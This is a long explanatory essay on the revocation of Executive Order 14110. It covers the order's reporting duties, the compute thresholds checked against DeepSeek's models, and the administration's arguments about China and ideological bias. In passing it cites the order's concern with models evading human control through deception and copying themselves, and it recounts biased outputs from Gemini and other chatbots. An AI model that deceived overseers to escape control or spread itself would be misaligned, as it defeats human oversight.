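# The Trump administration's case for revoking Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

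## What Biden's order required and how it was revoked

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's order on artificial intelligence (AI), signed on 30 October 2023. The order had assigned AI-related tasks to most of the federal government and required developers of the largest models to report to the Department of Commerce. Trump, his officials and the Republican Party have argued that the order burdened American companies in a race with China, that it wrote left-wing ideas into AI, and that it was based on fear of hypothetical risks. Judging these arguments requires knowing what the order contained and when each argument first appeared.

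### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power. A president therefore needs a statute that allows an order to impose requirements on private companies. The next president can cancel the order with a signature.

The last section of Biden's order set the usual limits. Agencies had to act within existing law and budgets, and nobody gained a right to enforce the order in court. The order also defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators, bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission that Congress partly shielded from White House control. It only "encouraged" these regulators to use powers they already had.

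### Eight principles and a long list of tasks

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It opens with eight principles for federal agencies:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The country should promote innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
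4. AI policy should advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumers should keep their existing legal protections.
6. The government should protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. The government should manage the risks of its own use of AI and hire people who understand it.
8. The United States should lead abroad, on safeguards as well as on technology.

The rest of the order mostly assigned tasks to agencies, usually with a deadline in days. Many of these tasks were meant to promote AI. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and 540 days to set up at least four new AI research institutes. Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for foreign AI experts. He told the patent office to explain how it would treat inventions made with AI's help, and he discouraged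 agencies from broadly banning their staff from using generative AI.

Other tasks dealt with risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could help someone create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, had to assess each year how AI might make it more vulnerable.

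### The duties on companies

The order's direct duties on private companies take up about two of its 36 pages, in section 4.2. Biden based the main duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to put them into effect.

The section depends on the term "dual-use foundation model", which Biden's order defined as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks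 by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

That definition depends on a model's capabilities, which nobody can check before the model exists. The order therefore also set reporting thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones.

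| Who had to report | Threshold | What they had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security, control of the model weights, safety-test results |
| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

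An operation is a single calculation on whole numbers or decimals. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model up to the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the training would take some weeks. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are small and raise concerns about weapons.

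Developers had to report on an ongoing basis, and their reports had three parts. The requirement also applied to companies that had only shown an intent to build such a model.

The first part covered any current or planned work on training or producing the model, including physical and digital protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers. The second covered who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and how the company guarded them. The third covered the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and anything the company had done to improve safety. Until NIST published that guidance, the company had to report the results of any tests it had already run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.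 The section did not explicitly require companies to run tests, though a duty to report results under a government standard comes fairly close to such a requirement.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to use his emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks to propose rules for cloud companies. American providers would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a very large model that could be used for malicious hacking, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

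Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report information to the government. The order did not require them to get a licence or other permission before training or releasing a model, and it gave no official the power to delay a release or withdraw a model from the market.

Other sections of the order pointed toward further regulation. Section 4.3 directed officials to work towards making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. Section 4.4 called for recommendations from the Secretary of Homeland Security on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. Section 4.6 called for advice, including on regulation, about models whose weights anyone can download. Although a reader in 2024 could cite these sections as evidence that the order was the start of a regulatory regime,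 they commissioned reports and further steps and did not by themselves bind any developer.

### From a rally promise to the revoking order

About a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, he said he would do so on his first day back in office and would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. In the same speech, he accused Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, of using AI to censor political speech.

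Biden's order is an odd target for that complaint, because nothing in it tells anyone to police what citizens post. The closest provisions concern ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated images, audio and text, and the labelling guidance they called for covered the government's own publications. Trump still kept repeating his promise to revoke the order, and by November 2024 The Washington Times (2024) described that promise as nearly a year old.

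By then, repealing the order was party policy. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in the economy chapter of its election platform. In the first, the party promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The platform is dated 8 July 2024, when a committee of the Republican National Committee voted for it. Some reports date it to 15 July, when delegates at the party convention formally adopted it (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*).

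Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which he signed on inauguration day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a message to Congress, reproduces the full text. Trump's order mostly lists 78 Biden-era actions by date. Biden's AI order is the fifty-ninth, item (ggg), between an order ending Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

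Trump gave his reasons for the whole list in two opening paragraphs. He accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and cited diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders, and "climate extremism". He did not mention AI there, and the words "artificial intelligence" occur only once in the document, in the title of item (ggg).

The paragraphs containing the complaint about DEI give no reason why AI policy needed to change. The complaint may have been meant to cover Biden's AI order, which included a principle on equity, but the same paragraphs also had to cover an order of succession at the Department of Agriculture.

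### The first reasons about AI

Trump gave those reasons three days later, on 23 January 2025, when he signed a replacement order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write the strategy that became the AI Action Plan. He also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He ordered a search for existing policies that were holding AI back but, as Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time, did not name any.

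The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), was blunter. It clearly drew on the July 2024 platform, repeating that Biden's order was "dangerous" and that it "hinders AI innovation". But where the platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", the January 2025 fact sheet said it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The fact sheet added that the order's burdensome requirements for companies would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

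The fact sheet repeats the line about bias and social agendas, but as a standard for future AI systems, whereas the platform had used the complaint about ideology to attack Biden's order. The main charge against the order was now economic, which is easier to check against section 4.2.

Neither the January 2025 replacement order nor its fact sheet mentions China or accuses Biden's officials of being too frightened of AI. Vice President JD Vance made that accusation prominent at a summit in Paris in February, three weeks after the revocation.

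The other two officials who argued the case most often held posts named in Trump's replacement order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was special adviser for AI and crypto, or "czar". Trump picked him on 5 December 2024 (Nover, *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*). Reuters reported his departure on 26 March 2026, before Trump signed the June 2026 order on early government access to the most capable models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025, and he was still in office in November 2026 (Donovan, 2026, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*). He and Sacks have co-chaired the president's council of outside science advisers since Sacks left the czar's post (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Jay Clayton,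 the director of national intelligence, took over the White House AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

### Which order did the revoking

The administration's own documents are inconsistent about which order revoked Biden's. In its January fact sheet, the White House listed the revocation among the effects of "today's executive order", meaning the replacement order, Executive Order 14179. Trump made the same claim in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order against state AI laws, writing that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. Other bodies have repeated the error. The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies (2026) credits the replacement order with the revocation and also misdates its signing to 20 January.

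The legal record indicates that Executive Order 14148, rather than the order that replaced Biden's, revoked Executive Order 14110. Biden had used a standing national emergency over cyberattacks to support his rules for cloud companies, so Trump had to tell Congress when those rules lost their basis. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which the White House sent with the text of the revoking order, Trump reported that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order. The editors' notes to the US Code, in a legal publisher's copy titled Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, also attribute the revocation to item (ggg) of that order. Trump's replacement order supports this reading because it refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which describes the revocation as already done.

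The three-day difference is trivial for most purposes, but it means that the revoking order contains no argument about AI and that every official argument about AI is a justification after the fact. Trump had been promising the revocation for over a year, so the absence of an argument in the order does not show that he lacked reasons.

### What survived the revocation

Revoking an executive order does not undo what agencies have done under it. In the revoking order, Trump told two White House policy councils to review all actions taken under the 78 items it revoked. In the replacement order, he added a review specific to AI, by his science adviser, Sacks and the national security adviser. They were to identify any actions that might hinder American dominance, and agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

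Those last words matter for formal regulations, which an agency can generally undo only by going through rule-making again. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 Biden's order had already led to one such rule, on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes apply to AI. Guidance was easier to withdraw, but it also stayed in place until someone withdrew it.

Trump also left one of Biden's AI orders in place at first. Biden had signed it on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, to open federal land to AI data centres. Shivaram (2025) reported in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* that Trump wanted to keep it. Its late date doesn't explain why it was left off the list of 78, which includes an order Biden signed two days later. Trump replaced the data-centre order with his own in July 2025.

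Trump singled out only two documents for revision, both memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, which also sets management rules for agencies. M-24-10 governed how agencies used AI, and M-24-18 governed how they bought it. Biden's order had dictated much of M-24-10: a chief AI officer in every agency, governance boards in the large ones, and minimum safeguards wherever the government's use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These requirements applied to the government and affected AI companies only as suppliers.

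Trump gave the budget office 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise the Biden memoranda. On 3 April it replaced them outright with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The new memoranda put far more weight on speed and removing obstacles to adoption. They also kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards and, for uses the budget office now called "high-impact", minimum safeguards such as testing before deployment.

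## The argument that the order burdened American companies in a race with China

On 27 January 2025, a week after the revocation, David Sacks defended it in a post on X. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones and reportedly cost far less to build. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be. He said Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

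Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Biden's order put heavy burdens on American AI developers.
2. Those burdens slowed the developers down.
3. China would not put the same burdens on its own developers.
4. The American lead was small, and losing it would do the country grave harm.
5. The order therefore had to go.

The first three premises are in Sacks's post. He restated the first in a speech in June 2025, describing the order as "100 pages" of burdensome regulation. He gave an estimate for the fourth in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, an interview the day after his post. He said that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and that the American lead was three to six months. He gave the same range in June.

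Kratsios (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that September, in written testimony titled *AI've Got a Plan*, that the United States had held a "comfortable lead" in 2020 and that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly". He did not mention Biden's order, which existed for only the last 14 months of that period, though a listener could easily blame Biden for the change.

Allies outside government made the argument before the election. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME in July 2024 that the order created "complex burdens on small businesses" and risked giving up America's edge to China. After the revocation, the Lexington Institute, a think tank, published a commentary, *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, that praised Trump for calling out the dangers of "government overreach".

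Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if lifting the burden required revoking the whole order. The order also sped up visas for AI experts and gave researchers computing power. A president worried about the duties on companies could have revoked only section 4.2. Neither Sacks in his post nor Kratsios in his testimony explains why that would not have been enough.

### What the reporting duty cost

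Sacks's page count is less exaggerated than it looks, because the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register are set in three columns of small print and could fill about 100 typed pages. The word "regulation" is more misleading, since only about two of the 36 pages put duties directly on companies.

The Commerce Department estimated the cost of those reporting duties when it proposed a rule to make them permanent. Its Bureau of Industry and Security released the proposal on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), and the Federal Register (2024) published it two days later.

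Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter for seven quarters. The bureau also proposed to narrow the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

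The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. At $500 an hour, which is closer to a lawyer's rate than an engineer's, the survey would cost the whole industry $2.5 million a year. An agency has reasons to keep such an estimate low, but even ten times that amount would be minor for a company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

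Szabo's complaint about small businesses does not apply well to the reporting duty. The bureau described every company above the thresholds as a "well-resourced" technology company, because small firms do not usually have access to that much computing power.

Commerce never made the rule final, but companies did have to answer a survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to those it had identified as developing or planning such models. The revocation ended the duty to report safety tests, as the law firm Davis Polk noted. Companies might have shared some of that information anyway. According to TIME, most leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to give governments safety-test information voluntarily.

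The number of reports would have grown, however. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The first model known to pass it was Grok-3, according to the research group Epoch AI. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the revocation, and presumably planned it while the order was in force. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Commerce could have raised the threshold to limit the number of companies, and had mentioned doing so, but developers could not count on it.

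### Whether the order would have covered DeepSeek's model

Since Sacks cited R1 in support of the revocation, it matters whether an American company building the same model would have had anything to report. A standard approximation gives the answer:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, training requires roughly six operations per active parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and roughly four more are used to adjust the parameters. Commerce's proposal likewise counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

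R1 has the same size and general design as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of large language models. The calculation is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters overstates the computation, but even that gives only about 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. DeepSeek gave R1 further training in reasoning, but that stage would have had to use about 29 times as much computation as V3's whole training run for the total to reach the threshold.

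The computing cluster was also too small to meet the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. V3's training took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. To reach the threshold, each chip would have needed a theoretical maximum more than 140 times that rate, far beyond any chip on the market.

An American company that trained a model the way DeepSeek did would therefore have been below both thresholds, so the reporting duty cannot explain why a Chinese company built R1 and an American one did not. OpenAI had also released a comparable model, o1, months earlier, while the order was in force.

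The calculation does not settle whether the order slowed companies planning much larger models, since those companies did have to report. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, made a different criticism. It told Commerce that computing thresholds were a poor measure of risk, could miss capable models that used less computation, and could disproportionately burden open-source projects. The calculation lends weight to this criticism, because R1 is a capable model that the threshold would have missed. But ITIF also wrote that collecting data on the industry would help the government, so its comment reads more like a case for a better threshold than for no reporting.

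Sacks had another explanation for DeepSeek's progress. In a television interview quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their answers to huge numbers of questions. If so, DeepSeek caught up partly by copying American work, which is unrelated to the order's reporting requirements. In a Fox Business report, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but the remedies he proposed were faster innovation and tighter export controls on chips.

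### The rules that companies could expect

A defender of the first premise can reply that the main burden was the prospect of further regulation, rather than the hours spent on reports. Companies plan training runs and data centres years ahead, so they respond to expected rules as well as current ones. Biden's order asked officials for advice on regulating models and let the Secretary of Commerce redefine the reporting thresholds without going back to Congress, so companies could reasonably see a small reporting duty as the first stage of broader regulation.

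The law firm Hinckley Allen warned that, under Commerce's proposal, officials might use companies' answers to design future export controls, and Chinese hackers might steal the answers from the government.

New controls followed on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, when Commerce issued a rule that revised export controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models. The rule came under existing export regulations, so revoking Biden's order did not remove it. Commerce had to announce the rule's withdrawal separately on 13 May, as Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm, reported.

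Government purchasing may also have put pressure on companies. Under Biden's policy, federal agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. A company that wanted federal customers would have had to design and document its products accordingly, and it might well have sold the same version to everyone else. This probably affected more companies than the reporting duty did. But Trump's budget office kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses when it rewrote the policy, so the administration evidently found some such conditions acceptable.

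Some agencies might also have written binding rules. The review Trump ordered covered regulations as well as policies (Mintz, 2025), so it could include them.

These replies make a fair case for revoking the order as a precaution, but they give less support to Sacks's claim that it had already "hamstrung" companies. Expected rules can hamstring companies only if they change their plans in response, and his post names no company that did.

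### The objection to governing by decree

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to Biden's use of an executive order, regardless of competition with China or the cost of compliance. "The White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree," he said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. On this view, Biden tried to "go at it alone" on a subject that belongs to Congress.

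Thierer's objection is weak against most of the order, since presidents routinely instruct agencies. It is stronger against section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act to place duties on private companies. The Act lets the president require reports from any person when needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In its proposal, Commerce defended the duties by arguing that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which advanced models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. Commerce added that the government had to prepare for enemies using such models too.

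A critic can answer that a 1950 law on industrial capacity is a strange basis for asking companies whether their models can copy themselves, and that open-ended quarterly reports look more like supervision than a study. Commerce could reply that the statute is broad and that its definition of national defence includes homeland security. The revocation ended the dispute before a court decided it.

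Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, objected to the thresholds themselves. In December 2023, according to TIME, he criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the operations the order counted). He complained that the government was intervening at the research stage. This is also an objection of principle, which a developer could share even if it found the paperwork trivial.

Thierer's objection seems to be the best of the arguments from Trump's allies, but it supports having Congress decide what developers must report, which is a separate issue from the race with China. In July 2024 Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it, and TIME thought it unlikely that any would become law soon.

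### China's rules and the value of a lead

Sacks's "Obviously not" is only partly right. Fortune's report on his post (2025) pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. China may never have copied the duties in section 4.2, which would make the third premise literally true. But the argument also requires that Chinese developers faced no comparable burdens of another kind, because otherwise the American duties did not put American companies at a disadvantage.

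Both administrations accepted the fourth premise. Biden's Commerce Department wrote in its proposal that the American defence industry would need advanced models to remain internationally competitive. It wanted the reports partly so that the government could decide whether to "stimulate development" of such models. The administrations disagreed about whether reporting would help or hinder that development.

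In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. The poll suggests that many Americans would accept some delay, though it does not show that losing the lead would be harmless.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The second premise, that the order slowed American developers, is the hardest to test. The obvious test is whether the American lead shrank under the order and recovered after its revocation, but estimates of the lead vary widely by method.

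The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, so that the chance of success depended on the difference between the two. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier. Its odds of solving a given task were less than a tenth of those of GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison.

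CAISI found that V4 Pro did better on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, where it looked about level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Estimates of the model's lag therefore ranged from two to eight months.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. A week later, British and American government testers found it well below the best American models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth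 behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The autumn's reports also seemed to conflict. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run *China Daily*, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, since a few points can represent many months of progress on a test where most leading models score close to the maximum.

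Sacks put the American lead over China at three to six months in January 2025, and CAISI put it at eight months in spring 2026. Their methods differed too much for a supporter of the revocation to conclude from these figures that American companies sped up once they were free of the order. Sacks judged from the release dates of two similar models, while CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks, some of which no developer could have practised on. If the 2026 estimate were based on DeepSeek's choice of tests, the comparison would show the lead shrinking.

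On an Epoch AI index that compares AI models, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That period includes the nearly 15 months Biden's order was in force, as well as time before and after it. American companies therefore kept their lead under the order, though they might have had a larger one without it.

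Too much else changed in those years to attribute movements in the gap to the order. American export controls restricted China's supply of advanced chips. Chinese developers found cheaper ways to train models, and the American government accused them of industrial-scale distillation. American companies began using AI to speed up their own research, which the Council on Foreign Relations gave as a reason the gap might be widening. Any of the Chinese advances could explain a narrowing before January 2025, and chips or faster research could explain an American lead after it.

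More useful evidence would be a training run that a company postponed, or a model that it kept just under 10^26 operations to avoid reporting. Neither Sacks's post nor Kratsios's testimony gives such an example. A year after the revocation, Sacks was still warning that America "could lose the AI race". *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that the burden he had in mind by then was the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws.

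## The argument that the order wrote left-wing ideas into AI

The 2024 Republican platform accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI but did not name any. Trump's replacement order was just as general, demanding systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Paris the following month, Vance repeated the point about bias.

Sacks was more specific on episode 270 of the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. The episode came out on 24 April 2026 (All-In, 2026), about a month after he left his White House post. Jason Calacanis asked him what AI would look like under a Kamala Harris administration. Sacks said that there would be no data centres and that officials would be "using AI to censor us" and "promoting DEI values through AI". He added, "That was in the Biden executive order." The quotations come from Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalist Says America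 Is “Very Fortunate” To Have Trump*.

The remark about data centres is wrong, because Biden opened federal land to them in his last week in office. The DEI remark is worth examining, since the order has a section on equity and civil rights.

"Promoting DEI values through AI" could describe three quite different policies:

- enforcing existing anti-discrimination law against people who use AI, for example to hire or lend
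- making equity a goal of federal AI policy
- telling developers what a model should say

Public anger about "woke AI" mostly concerns models' output, and much of it goes back to a product Google launched in February 2024.

### Google's image generator

That month Google's AI assistant, Gemini, began generating pictures of people. Users soon found that it changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google switched the feature off within weeks, explaining that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

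Trump still used the episode as his lead example in a July 2025 executive order on the AI that the government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) mentions altered pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings but does not name Google.

This probably became the standard example because the race of the Founding Fathers is not in dispute. Most complaints about political bias in AI concern questions on which people disagree, so an answer that seems biased to one user may seem accurate to another. Google had also confirmed that the errors came from a deliberate attempt to show diversity rather than a random fault.

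But the decision was Google's. Nothing in Biden's order concerns the race or sex of people in generated pictures, and the order was less than four months old when Gemini's pictures appeared. The budget office's guidance on how agencies should use AI was not due until late March 2024, and NIST's guidelines on testing models were not due until late July. Google also had its own reasons, having promised in its 2018 AI principles to avoid unfair bias.

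### Enforcing anti-discrimination law

Section 7 of Biden's order, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", takes up about three of its 36 pages in the Federal Register. Much of it applies existing law to new tools. Biden told the Attorney General to support agencies in enforcing existing civil rights laws where AI was involved, and to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing, including where AI could make law enforcement more efficient.

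The order gave the Department of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI. It also required the housing department to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act. That guidance was meant to tell landlords how to comply with a law that already applied to them and that remained in force after Trump revoked the order.

If this is what the charge means, the order's text supports it. But the "left-wing idea" is then that civil rights law applies to decisions made with software, which few Republicans would object to in general.

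A narrower objection concerns the order's treatment of lending. It encouraged, but did not require, two financial regulators to make companies check their lending models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups". A disparity is a difference in outcomes, and a lending model that isn't given an applicant's race can still produce one, for instance because average incomes differ between groups. Left and right have argued for decades about whether the law should treat such differences as suspect. Biden's order sided with those who think it should, while in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcement based on them.

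### Equity as a goal of federal policy

Section 2(d), the order's principle on equity, goes beyond enforcing the law. It requires AI policies to be "consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights" and commits the administration to building on Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity.

The goal also appears in the order's detailed instructions. The budget office had to have agencies assess "disparate impacts", meaning unequal effects on different groups, where their use of AI affected people's rights or safety. The Department of Agriculture's guidance on automated benefit systems had to make it possible to analyse whether the systems "achieve equitable outcomes". A task force on federal hiring had to circulate "diversity, inclusion, and accessibility best practices".

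The order required the health department to plan for the "incorporation of equity principles" in medical AI, using data that represented the whole population. This has an ordinary medical reason, since a diagnostic tool trained mostly on one group of patients may work badly on others. The order's hiring instruction is closer to what the administration means by DEI.

Critics are therefore right that Biden made equity a goal of AI policy, and a president elected to end that agenda had a real reason to remove these passages. But the passages set goals for government departments, while Sacks's claim was about values promoted through AI itself.

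### What a model should say

The strongest textual support for Sacks is Section 3(d), which defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". Developers above the reporting threshold had to report the results of tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidelines. If those guidelines covered discriminatory outputs, a developer would have had to report how its model performed on them.

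The order does not define "discriminatory." The word clearly covers a hiring tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but an official with strong views might stretch it to cover a chatbot's answer about affirmative action.

Even so, the order only required companies to report test results. It set no minimum score for models and gave no official the power to demand changes to them. The interim list of test topics, which applied until NIST published its guidelines, did not include discrimination.

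Section 10.1 comes closer to regulating the output of AI models. It required the budget office to make recommendations to agencies about safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. "Misleading" and "inflammatory" can be read broadly, and someone who already feared official censorship would reasonably dislike them. But the recommendations concerned the agencies' own use of AI.

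The order's text therefore supports the claims about enforcement and policy goals, but not the claim that Biden told developers what their models should say.

### Influence without a command

The administration's best reply is that the government can shape a model without requiring companies to change it. NIST decides what counts as a flaw, agencies prefer to buy products without that flaw, and companies that want federal customers sell everyone else the same model.

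This mechanism is plausible, and parts of it existed. In July 2024 NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, which Biden's order had called for. It listed harmful bias among twelve risks and suggested ways to test for it, all voluntary. A year later, Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to DEI from its risk framework, a change that would matter only if people paid attention to the framework. Kratsios has said that the AI Safety Institute tested for DEI issues.

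Evidence that any of this changed a model is harder to find. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was still looking for it in March 2025, two months after the revocation. He asked 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he wanted to know whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them. An email from an official followed by a change to a model would be the right kind of evidence.

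Besides the altered historical figures, Trump's July 2025 order describes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and another whose answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It does not attribute any of these responses to a federal official, and it never mentions Biden's order.

The evidence is better for informal pressure before the order. In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. This might have encouraged Google's tuning of Gemini, although the company's own principles were five years older. Trump could not undo that promise by revoking an order signed three months later.

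Sacks stated the underlying worry most forcefully in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted as a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). He preferred the term "Orwellian AI" because he thought "woke AI" made the problem sound trivial. People increasingly get their facts and history from AI systems. If those systems distort answers to suit whoever holds power, users may never notice, because they don't see the undistorted answer. This makes the distortion harder to detect than the deletion of a post, whose author can complain.

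His examples were mainly state laws, especially Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". A developer that can be liable when its model contributes to unequal outcomes, but cannot foresee every use, may find it easiest to protect itself by building a correction for those outcomes into the model. Trump made a similar complaint about the Colorado law in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

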